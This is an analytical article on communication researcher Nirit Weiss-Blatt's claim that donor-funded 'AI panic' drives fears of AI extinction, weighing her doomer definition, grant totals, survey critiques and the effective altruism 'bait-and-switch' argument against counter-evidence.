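# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critique of the AI existential-risk movement as a funded "AI panic"

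## Nirit Weiss-Blatt and what she means by "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how journalists and public relations staff talk about technology. Since 2023 she has argued that the fear of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) has spread largely because a few wealthy donors pay for organisations that warn of it, and news media repeat the warnings without asking who is paying. She calls the result "AI panic" and the people who promote it "AI doomers", a label most of them reject.

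Weiss-Blatt studied social media companies before she turned to AI. She is a former research fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School, and her book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021) is about the techlash, the turn of press and public opinion against large technology companies in the late 2010s. She used media-monitoring software to find when critical coverage of each company peaked, analysed how the companies responded to their scandals, and interviewed technology journalists and public relations professionals. According to Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who endorsed the book, its main finding is that coverage soured with the election of Donald Trump, when journalists blamed internet companies for his rise and did not examine their own part in it. Will Rinehart, writing in The Dispatch, interpreted her as blaming Cambridge Analytica, the political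 consultancy at the centre of a Facebook data scandal. On either account, the causes lie in politics and newsrooms more than in changes in the products, and she brought a similar suspicion to the coverage of AI.

Her articles on AI have appeared mainly in Techdirt, a technology policy blog, and in AI Panic, the free newsletter she started in 2023. Reletter's directory entry, *AI PANIC*, listed 27 issues by about June 2026. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an undated article for Freethink, she described the text as a small part of her "upcoming book" on AI doomerism. The article cites a January 2025 newsletter, and Freethink's author page, *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*, listed it by early October of that year. The book does not seem to be out, since the biography under her April 2026 film review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, names only the newsletter and the techlash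 book.

### Existential risk, effective altruism and the rationalists

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two overlapping movements made AI the leading example. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum created by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its members try to improve their reasoning and decisions. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and argues that a machine far more capable than people could kill everyone by using the atoms in their bodies for some other goal. The other movement, effective altruism (EA), tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members give priority to existential risk because the stakes are so large. They count a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people as equivalent to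 the certain death of eighty million.

Weiss-Blatt treats the two movements as nearly one, and some insiders do much the same. She quotes the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who admitted to "slightly conflating" EA, rationalism and AI doomerism because separating them was hard work. She also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who recalled that rationalists pitched AI as a charitable priority to the effective altruists they knew.

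Weiss-Blatt argues that donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, fund hundreds of AI-risk groups, which shape surveys and media coverage. She says this coverage moves lawmakers towards strict rules, and that the rhetoric of extinction radicalises some followers. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since a donor can fund a group that no journalist ever quotes. Some influence also reached AI companies directly, without surveys or media coverage. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Weiss-Blatt reads this as a boast that proves her point about influence, but the influence Habryka describes came mostly from executives and researchers reading essays, posting on the forum and attending workshops.

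### Who counts as a doomer

She defined the label in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a Techdirt article of 14 April 2023. The occasion was a question from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. Marcus doubted that robots would take over the world but feared that a glut of plausible misinformation would undermine democracy, and asked whether that made him a doomer. Weiss-Blatt replied with six criteria, to which Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, added a seventh. A doomer, on this definition:

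1. makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity;
2. offers no evidence for them;
3. has watched or read too much science fiction;
4. says that AI has godlike power and must therefore be stopped;
5. believes that only he and a few "chosen ones" can stop it;
6. concludes that frightened people should support his work, with a dollar sign to show what kind of support she means;
7. ignores trade-offs, preferring vague, top-down precautions and rarely discussing how they would work or what they would cost.

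A person has to meet every criterion to be a doomer, and Marcus does not. Weiss-Blatt says that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a prominent social media critic, "meet all seven". She does not go through the criteria for either man, and some fit Yudkowsky poorly. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes his writing at length. In 2022 he called survival "unattainable", and a year later, in Time magazine, he asked governments to shut down large training runs by international agreement. Neither is a claim that he and a chosen few can save the world. He also openly acknowledged the downsides of his proposal, writing that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to prevent such runs, a trade most readers will find appalling.

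A deeper problem with the list is that its second criterion makes bad evidence part of the meaning of "AI doomer", and its sixth does the same for asking for money. "AI doomers have no evidence" and "AI doomers profit from fear" are therefore true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and neither can count as a discovery about people who warn of extinction. To apply the label to someone, a critic must first show that the person has no evidence and is asking for money, and the label then adds nothing to what the critic has shown. A researcher who warned of extinction with good evidence, or who had nothing to gain, would fall outside the definition and so would not count against any general claim about doomers.

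By 2026 Weiss-Blatt was using the word more loosely. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) applies "AI Doomerism" to people who believe that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction and are generally willing to estimate its probability. Her example is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the risk above ten per cent. This definition is easy to apply, but it includes a far larger and more varied set of people, many of whom work at AI companies, and it doesn't mention evidence, science fiction or fundraising. Whatever she showed about Harris and Yudkowsky in 2023 therefore does not apply to everyone the word now covers.

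### Panic marketing and panic as a business

In her 2023 article, Weiss-Blatt distinguishes two ways of profiting from alarm. One is "AI panic marketing," the use of fear to sell an actual product. Her example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had described the bad outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us" and had called the move to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Her reasoning is that a machine that might end the world sounds very powerful, which appeals to investors and recruits. She borrows this from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had pointed out that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's sales pitch, because advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

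Weiss-Blatt uses "panic as a business" for cases where people make their career and income from selling alarm. She puts Harris, Yudkowsky and the EA institutes in this category, and considers them worse than Altman, who also has other products to sell. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, a short blog post about a talk that Harris co-presented, Weiss-Blatt (2023) breaks the method into frightening people with monstrous AI, frightening them with dubious survey statistics, and distracting them from the real issues.

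The marketing theory explains why a company would tolerate frightening talk, but it is weaker as an account of what the company's leaders believe. Weiss-Blatt herself cites some evidence against it, a story Altman shared in 2016 about swapping end-of-the-world scenarios with friends and keeping guns, gold and gas masks in case of need. That was six years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no such product to advertise.

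Later testimony also suggests that the fear is sincere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reports that some people took the resignation for a publicity stunt, though Coxon had written in a post, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their fear, whereas panic marketing would exaggerate it. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, though it came from someone who was leaving the job, and people can be sincere but mistaken.

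None of this addresses panic as a business, where the incentive is real but different. Altman's warnings help to sell OpenAI's models, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building them. The two men share a vocabulary and very little else, so evidence that one of them is marketing is not evidence about the other. People who earn a living by warning about AI are like fire inspectors, whose income also depends on a danger. Their income is a reason to check their claims against evidence about AI itself.

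### Panic and proportion

"Panic" implies that people are more afraid than they should be. Sociologists have developed this idea into the concept of "moral panic". Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) examines the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, mods and rockers, in seaside towns in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a condition, episode or group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The media stereotype it, and editors, clergy, politicians and accredited experts pronounce on what to do. In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this account into five criteria: heightened concern, hostility towards the people held responsible, broad agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the danger, and volatility, meaning that the panic flares up and dies down quickly.

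They also distinguished panics that rise from the public, panics engineered by an elite, and panics promoted by interest groups. Weiss-Blatt's account is closest to the last, but the journalists she interviewed for Freethink mostly offered explanations of the first kind. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said that people pay more attention to threatening news, and Benj Edwards of Ars Technica said that a lifetime of science fiction had primed everyone to expect a machine takeover. Neither explanation depends on donor funding. It is also unclear how far the alarm dominated the press. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* credits her with documenting a tendency "in some quarters" to lead with extinction, but adds that several studies find AI coverage as a whole to be industry-led and far from dominated by negative angles.

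The most important test is proportion, which requires a measure of the danger that is independent of both those raising the alarm and those dismissing it. Cohen could compare newspaper reports of seaside riots with the modest damage they caused. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest looking for invented or inflated figures, for equal or greater harms that get less attention, and for earlier periods when the same harm was just as common but nobody worried. These methods work for harms that can be counted, such as muggings or drug deaths, but not for human extinction. The 2023 article quotes the writer Michael Shermer, who told Yudkowsky that a person is far more likely to die from lightning, a collision with a deer or a peanut allergy than from AI. But this compares a record of past deaths with a forecast, and before a first extinction the record would be zero whether the danger was large or small.

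Whether "panic" is the right word depends on the size of the risk, which the two sides dispute. Weiss-Blatt's word fits if the risk is close to zero, but if Hubinger's figure of more than ten per cent is roughly right, the public reaction so far has been mild. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) defends the alarm by arguing that a small group of experts spent ten years making predictions about AI that sounded insane and kept proving right, while those who called AI a con were repeatedly wrong. That record is a fair reason to trust the group about the pace of progress, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, on which nobody has a track record.

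In the Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt calls the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" but does not explain what the holes are. She came closer in a 2026 newsletter issue about a review that examined the assumptions behind the arguments in 81 papers on existential risk from AI. Such a review can show that an argument is incomplete, but it does not supply the missing number.

Her paper with Thierer and Taylor Barkley, of the Abundance Institute, uses the related word "technopanic", which Thierer had defined as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies. That definition doesn't require the response to be excessive. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues say that the term does not mean a technology is harmless and that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats". They list signs of technopanic in a piece of writing: talk of godlike powers or end times, repeated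 allusions to films such as *The Terminator* followed by sympathy for violent action, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of trade-offs. This list is a better test than the seven criteria because a reader can apply it to a text without knowing anyone's motives or finances. However, it only detects overheated prose, and a warning written that way can still be true.

### "AI realism"

Weiss-Blatt argues that presenting AI as a choice between utopia and apocalypse crowds out everything in between, and she calls her alternative "AI realism". She does not claim that AI is safe or useless. The Reuters Institute describes her as worried that talk of extinction diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination, inequality and AI's environmental impact. She has since also disagreed with critics about the environmental impact, calling a warning about data centres and drinking water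 "highly misleading" in her 2026 film review.

Weiss-Blatt acknowledges security risks more readily than any other danger from AI. Her October 2026 essay opens with two critical flaws that experts had found with AI's help in PHP, the code behind roughly two-thirds of the web. She writes that Russian criminals using the same tools might have found them first, so AI presents "clear and present dangers" as well as the means to fight them. She then contrasts these "unsexy" threats with computers that spontaneously decide to eradicate humanity. The two are less separate than she suggests, because people worried about loss of control also have in mind the kind of system that can find flaws in most of the web's software.

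The Freethink article ends with four recommendations to journalists. The first is to provide context whenever a story raises fears of out-of-control AI, by asking who is warning, what frameworks shaped the warning and who funds the work. The second is to stop framing AI as either utopia or apocalypse and explain what it can and cannot do. The third is to avoid anthropomorphism, such as writing that an AI "wants" something. The fourth is to reward nuance by giving space to balanced commentators who bring evidence instead of the loudest pundits.

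Most of this advice is ordinary good practice, and few of the people she criticises would object to it as stated. The advice on anthropomorphism weakens the extinction argument less than she seems to expect. In a passage her paper quotes, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that if superintelligence destroyed humanity, it would probably be because it had "turned competent", with goals at odds with human ones, not because it had turned evil or conscious. A journalist who avoided words like "wants" would still have to address that claim.

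The advice on context is the most useful of the four, but she applies it the least evenly. She directs it at people who raise fears, though people who offer reassurance have sponsors too. The 2023 article counters the doomers with quotes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Spencer Ante of Meta Foresight, who says that leading providers take AI safety "very seriously". She gives both men's affiliations but doesn't ask what their employer stood to gain, though she asks what Harris and Yudkowsky stood to gain.

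## Her map of the money behind AI-risk groups

Weiss-Blatt's main evidence that wealthy donors fund the alarm about AI is a count of grants. She published her first total in December 2023 in a Techdirt article, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. By her count, effective altruist funders had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to what she calls the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem. Her figures came from the funders' websites and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), whose main donors are Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. She also counted grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money; the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects; and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder,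 Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

She left out grants for nearer problems, such as AI's effects on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. That suits her question, but the total still covers much more than warnings. A grant to a student who studies how neural networks work counts the same as a grant to campaign for a pause. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff on these donors and the groups they support, lists conferences, fellowships, internships and university research among what Open Philanthropy paid for. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team there handled AI governance and policy, wrote in late 2024 that most of its funding in this area had gone to training people and to basic research, and less to advocacy for particular measures.

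*The Ultimate Guide to "AI Existential Risk" Ecosystem*, a companion piece in Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, maps the organisations, which range from university labs to nonprofits and blogs, according to Roytburg's 2025 Fortune article, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

### From $500 million to $1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt's total tripled within a year, mostly because she added one organisation that her data had missed. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that her count of $500 million and a later one of $883 million had both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. Including its money brought the two totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

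*2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, published in Techdirt in December 2024, raised the figure to $1.6 billion. An endnote lists the two largest parts as about $780 million from Open Philanthropy, up from $735 million in her previous calculation, and $674 million for FLI. Together they make $1,454 million, which leaves about $146 million for all other funders. This is consistent with her earlier total of $883 million, which leaves $148 million after subtracting the $735 million from Open Philanthropy.

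Nearly all of FLI's share comes from a single gift. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, donated Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens, which FLI converted into $665 million. That is over 40 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's total, and FLI holds it as an endowment to be spent slowly. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that itself funds AI safety projects, FLI's list of grants for 2025 has eight entries worth $7.08 million, about one per cent of the gift. FLI spends more than that, because it also pays its own staff and runs its own campaigns. But Weiss-Blatt's total still combines FLI's endowment with money that another organisation has already given away. Without the gift, the total would be about $935 million.

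Her description of this as "Effective Altruism" money is also doubtful. Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency and chose the recipient himself. Tallinn co-founded FLI, so the personal ties to other donors are real, but an institute with hundreds of millions of its own needs Moskovitz's approval less than almost any other group on the map. A year earlier, Weiss-Blatt had written that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of FLI's funds. Campos and Schiff put Musk's early gift at $10 million, which would be less than two per cent of the later figure. When she learned of the tokens, she raised her figure for FLI's funds, which also meant that Musk was no longer its main backer.

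Other estimates of Open Philanthropy's giving are well below hers. Campos and Schiff estimate that it gave the field $330 million by 2023. Campos is an insider who founded the AI-risk nonprofit SaferAI, but AlgorithmWatch, which works on the present-day harms of algorithms, has almost the same figure. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports $336 million for AI safety research. Part of the gap comes from the dates covered. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports another $168 million in 2024 for technical safety, security and training people for the field. The rest probably comes from what she included. Her $780 million adds up three of the funder's categories: risks from advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and "capacity building" for work on such risks. She regards these as three names for funding AI safety groups, but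 catastrophic risks also include pandemics, and some of the money went to people who work on those.

Totals taken from public databases can also be too low. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's list of grants omits $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, though the funder had announced both elsewhere. Anyone repeating Weiss-Blatt's method in 2026 would miss this money.

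### The money since her count

Spending has since grown so much that the dispute over her total matters less. The table gives Manifund's estimates for some funders as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
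| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Major donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

The thirteen funders in the bulletin expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than Weiss-Blatt counted for a decade. That sum is rough, because some figures are upper limits and some money appears twice when one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 per cent of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. Moskovitz is also contributing $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn is contributing $34 million. Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated,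 and she correctly identifies whose it is.

Funding is becoming less concentrated, however. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that over $200 million of its giving that year, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation. The second-largest funder in 2026 may be a nonprofit whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders are paying for attacks on the industry.

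*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes the New York Post on a much higher estimate than hers. According to a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. AI grants alone seem unlikely to account for that sum, since Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, its largest year until then. The Post also quotes Nathan Leamer complaining of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer runs Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. That money is for elections and advertising, whereas much of Coefficient Giving's goes to research, so the two totals measure different kinds of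 influence.

### Is the movement "top-down"?

Weiss-Blatt concludes from the grants that concern about AI extinction is a top-down movement backed by a few billionaires, with no real grassroots. Other writers agree with much of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this produced a supply of trained people for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campos and Schiff compare the sector to other "elite-driven" efforts, such as the nuclear safety community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which is sympathetic to the cause, says that AI safety work traditionally "excluded the public by design".

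However, a movement can recruit among elites without letting its donors direct it, and a list of grants is poor evidence that it takes orders from them. The ideas are also older than most of the money. Yudkowsky's institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and Open Philanthropy started its AI programme in 2016. The donors mostly adopted a worry that a small group of writers and philosophers had already developed, then funded its growth. Some activists have no such backing, including the protest group Stop AI, which Weiss-Blatt herself describes as unfunded volunteers.

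The groups on her map also disagree about basic strategy. Some want to halt the development of advanced AI, while others think safety research is best done inside the leading companies. They have long argued over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics within the movement say the grant worsened the danger by helping OpenAI speed up AI progress. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees often campaign for different and sometimes nearly opposite policies, and that it has funded hundreds of people who reject major premises of its work, such as that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

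But donors can influence groups without instructing them. When Muehlhauser published these remarks, readers who knew the field replied that Good Ventures provides so much of the money that people plan their organisations around what it is likely to approve. One estimated that it supplied about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influences, a number Muehlhauser rejected. He did confirm that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said that other donors were willing to fund such work and that there were too few promising proposals. The exchange is better evidence of donor power than any funding total, because it concerns a specific kind of work that one foundation's preferences made harder to fund. It also suggests that donors' preferences can keep some groups from ever starting, an effect that Weiss-Blatt's map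 doesn't capture.

Roytburg collected two replies to her claim. Open Philanthropy said that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI has enormous potential but also "poses some unprecedented risks", and that the organization supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks. This answers the suggestion that it is hostile to technology, but not the point about concentration. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt suggests, and said that most people who fear AI are thinking of cheating, bias and lost jobs. If so, donors worried about extinction are unlikely to have created the public's distrust of AI, contrary to what the White House adviser David Sacks claimed when he cited her research. But it would also mean that few members of the public fear extinction from AI,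 which is close to what she means by "top-down".

### What funding can tell us about the risk

Adelstein also said that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Philosophers call this mistake, rejecting a belief because of where it came from, the genetic fallacy. The danger would be the same whether Moskovitz had paid for every article about AI and extinction or for none. Weiss-Blatt rarely says outright that the funding discredits the belief, but phrases such as "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" encourage readers to infer it.

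Funding can still affect how much weight the available evidence deserves. If one donor pays for most of the research on a question and prefers applicants who already take the danger seriously, there will be many worried researchers whether or not the danger is real. Campos and Schiff note that critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture", and that much of its research appears on forums without formal peer review. This is a good reason to put little trust in the number of worried experts, but not to assume that their arguments are bad. The same caution applies to research that AI companies pay for.

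Weiss-Blatt also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer of effective altruism, who complained that the half a billion dollars in her first count could have saved 100,000 lives if it had gone to fighting malaria. Effective altruists who favour AI work would answer that, with eight billion people alive, $500 million spent on AI saves more than 100,000 lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. Pinker's objection therefore holds only if the grants reduce the risk by less than that, which nobody can measure. Campos and Schiff point out that nobody gets feedback on which grants helped to prevent an extinction that doesn't happen, so donors rely on indirect signs and on their own views of where AI is heading.

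### The "bait-and-switch" argument

In April 2024 Weiss-Blatt went further and accused the founders of effective altruism of deceiving their own supporters. In her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that AI was the movement's aim from the start, and that malaria nets were a way to attract donors and recruits who would have found talk of machine takeover strange. She rejects the usual account that the movement began by fighting poverty and drifted towards AI around 2016.

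Most of her evidence comes from posts on three online forums. In 2011 a leading member using the name "utilitymonster" advised talking publicly about lives saved and letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered to him only because they brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander agreed with those who wanted to be "kind of quiet" in public about AI risk. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising group, said in 2018 that the group prioritized the long-term future but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

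She then describes how the movement recruited people. The Centre for Effective Altruism used what it called a funnel, with levels for audience, followers, participants, contributors, core members and leaders. It wrote in 2018 that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone to the next level. The movement's own 2017 survey found that newcomers usually joined out of concern about poverty and became more interested in AI over time. Weiss-Blatt bases her interpretation on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing" effective altruism from a "core" one. In the passages Weiss-Blatt quotes, Gleiberman argues that the two used the same words, such as "doing good", to mean different things, and that the credibility of the poverty work helped lead recruits step by step towards more radical ideas.

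The posts by Yudkowsky and Alexander are damaging because they show that two of the most influential writers in the rationalist community wanted the public to see less of a cause they considered vital. Some members felt misled, including Sam Hilton, who suspected a careers adviser of having a hidden agenda to push AI work. But the article needs more evidence to conclude that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead people. Yudkowsky did not found effective altruism. William MacAskill, who helped found it, wrote in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty if one accepts the arguments, but he said in the same message that saving a life in a poor country is still a good thing to do. He also observed that people often start with poverty and are later convinced about existential risk, which is as consistent with people changing their minds as it is with a trick.

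In other posts she quotes, members argue against concealment. Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute doubted that malaria nets should be the public face of the movement, and a 2019 guide for members recommended mentioning a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. Open Philanthropy and the careers group 80,000 Hours had already publicly made AI a priority in 2016.

Poverty work receives more money than one would expect if it were only an advertisement. In 2025 the two Coefficient Giving funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks made $409 million in grants, roughly 40 per cent of the money it directed. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1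 Billion* (2026) estimates that its earlier support for these charities, slightly over $1 billion in a decade, had saved more than 100,000 lives. Pinker accused the movement of giving up this life-saving work for AI.

Grants made in 2026 cannot show what anyone intended in 2012 or make the forum posts more candid. The health spending also depends partly on beliefs about AI. Coefficient Giving says it is speeding up its health spending mainly because it expects more money to be available later, but also because advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and future aid less necessary. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) promises faster spending across its other health programmes in 2026 and 2027. The billion for GiveWell's charities is a one-off increase, while Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is still rising.

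## Her case against the surveys, experiments and media coverage

Weiss-Blatt argues that the donors paid for a message as well as organisations, and that much of the evidence in that message fails when checked. The first evidence she checked in detail was a statistic in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and Aza Raskin. Harris shared a video of the talk on 13 April 2023. In it, they said three times that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. Harris repeated the figure on NBC and in the New York Times. Within two weeks Weiss-Blatt had called it false in Techdirt and asked the Times and Time magazine for corrections.

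### "Half of AI researchers"

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research project sponsored by Yudkowsky's institute, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, a rate of 17 per cent. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 149 people answered. It also asked how likely a human failure to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the 162 answers had a median of 10 per cent. Weiss-Blatt quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who counted only 81 people who gave an answer of 10 per cent or higher.

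Weiss-Blatt is right that 81 people are not half of 700, but they are exactly half of the 162 who answered the question. AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, so those 162 are a random sample of the respondents. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about 8 percentage points. If all 738 had answered the question, the share at 10 per cent or higher would probably have been between 42 and 58 per cent. The result was similar for a broader question about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", with 48 per cent of respondents choosing at least 10 per cent and a quarter choosing zero.

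Non-response is a much bigger problem. The true share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more would be about 9 per cent if everyone who never replied would have put it lower, and about 91 per cent if they would all have put it at 10 per cent or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but an error of 8 points is minor compared with that range.

The answers also depend on wording. Respondents gave extinction through loss of control a median of 10 per cent but extinction from AI by any route a median of 5 per cent, although the first is one way for the second to happen. AI Impacts suggests that this may reflect chance differences between the two groups or people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general one. Weiss-Blatt objects to the word "disempowerment" and to the lack of a time limit, and both objections are fair. Someone who expects people to survive but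 lose control of their future in 300 years could honestly answer 10 per cent. Harris left out that possibility when he summarised the result as a 10 per cent chance that "EVERYONE DIES".

She also attacks the researchers, some of whom came from Yudkowsky's institute, and compares them to the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr. studying vaccine safety. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that other researchers share her suspicion that effective altruist funding influenced the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask AI researchers about existential risk. AI Impacts published the wording of the questions and the anonymised answers, so anyone can check for bias.

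The objection about sample size does not apply to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later follow-up by Grace and her colleagues, which had 2,778 respondents. According to DailyAI, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as severe as extinction, depending on the question. "Half" therefore has support, but only at the top of the range. In a newer survey of AI researchers, covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent said it should.

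### Message testing

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt published *The AI Panic Campaign*, a two-part article about groups that test which warnings about AI work best. According to the Ben's Bites summary, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, the groups included the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. They surveyed people to find which descriptions of AI best convinced them that it could cause extinction, then compared the results by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. The groups also sent governments policy proposals, such as a ban on training AI systems with more than a certain amount of computing power. Weiss-Blatt concludes that they chose extreme language to create support for extreme rules.

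Campaigners reply that this is how people in a democracy get their government to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that politicians will side with the technology lobby unless the public demands otherwise, and point to successful campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights. Wilson, who also advocates testing outreach, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes reading about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent were more supportive of federal regulation.

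Political parties, charities and companies all test their messages, and a group that looks for the clearest way to express a sincere belief is not deceiving anyone. Choosing a campaign's subject because it works is more questionable, and some AI-risk campaigners now openly recommend this. Trippenbach and his colleagues want to campaign on jobs and children, which move people more than extinction does, to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks in general. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar approach, in which a parent worried about AI companions gradually learns about the wider dangers.

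This resembles the funnel Weiss-Blatt described in effective altruism, except that it starts with chatbots instead of malaria nets. The harms to children are real and both texts are public, so "deception" is too strong a word. Still, a parent who joins such a campaign would probably want to know that its organisers are more worried about something else.

### Paying for videos

Weiss-Blatt's main examples of paid media are two YouTube channels. By her count, Open Philanthropy gave $7,533,224 to Kurzgesagt and $4,265,355 to Rational Animations. She describes both as children's channels that spread prophecies of doom. Kurzgesagt makes animated videos about science in general, so its total is a poor measure of what anyone paid for warnings about AI. Her evidence about Rational Animations is better. The channel said it had discussed with its funder how videos work better if viewers can easily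 fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" and learn more. This shows that a donor and a creator discussed how to influence an audience, but not that the donor decided what the videos say.

The most revealing grant is a smaller one, the $500,000 that the Future of Life Institute gave Harris's Center for Humane Technology for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". Its stated purposes included making different groups' messages more consistent, which is close to what Weiss-Blatt means by a coordinated campaign.

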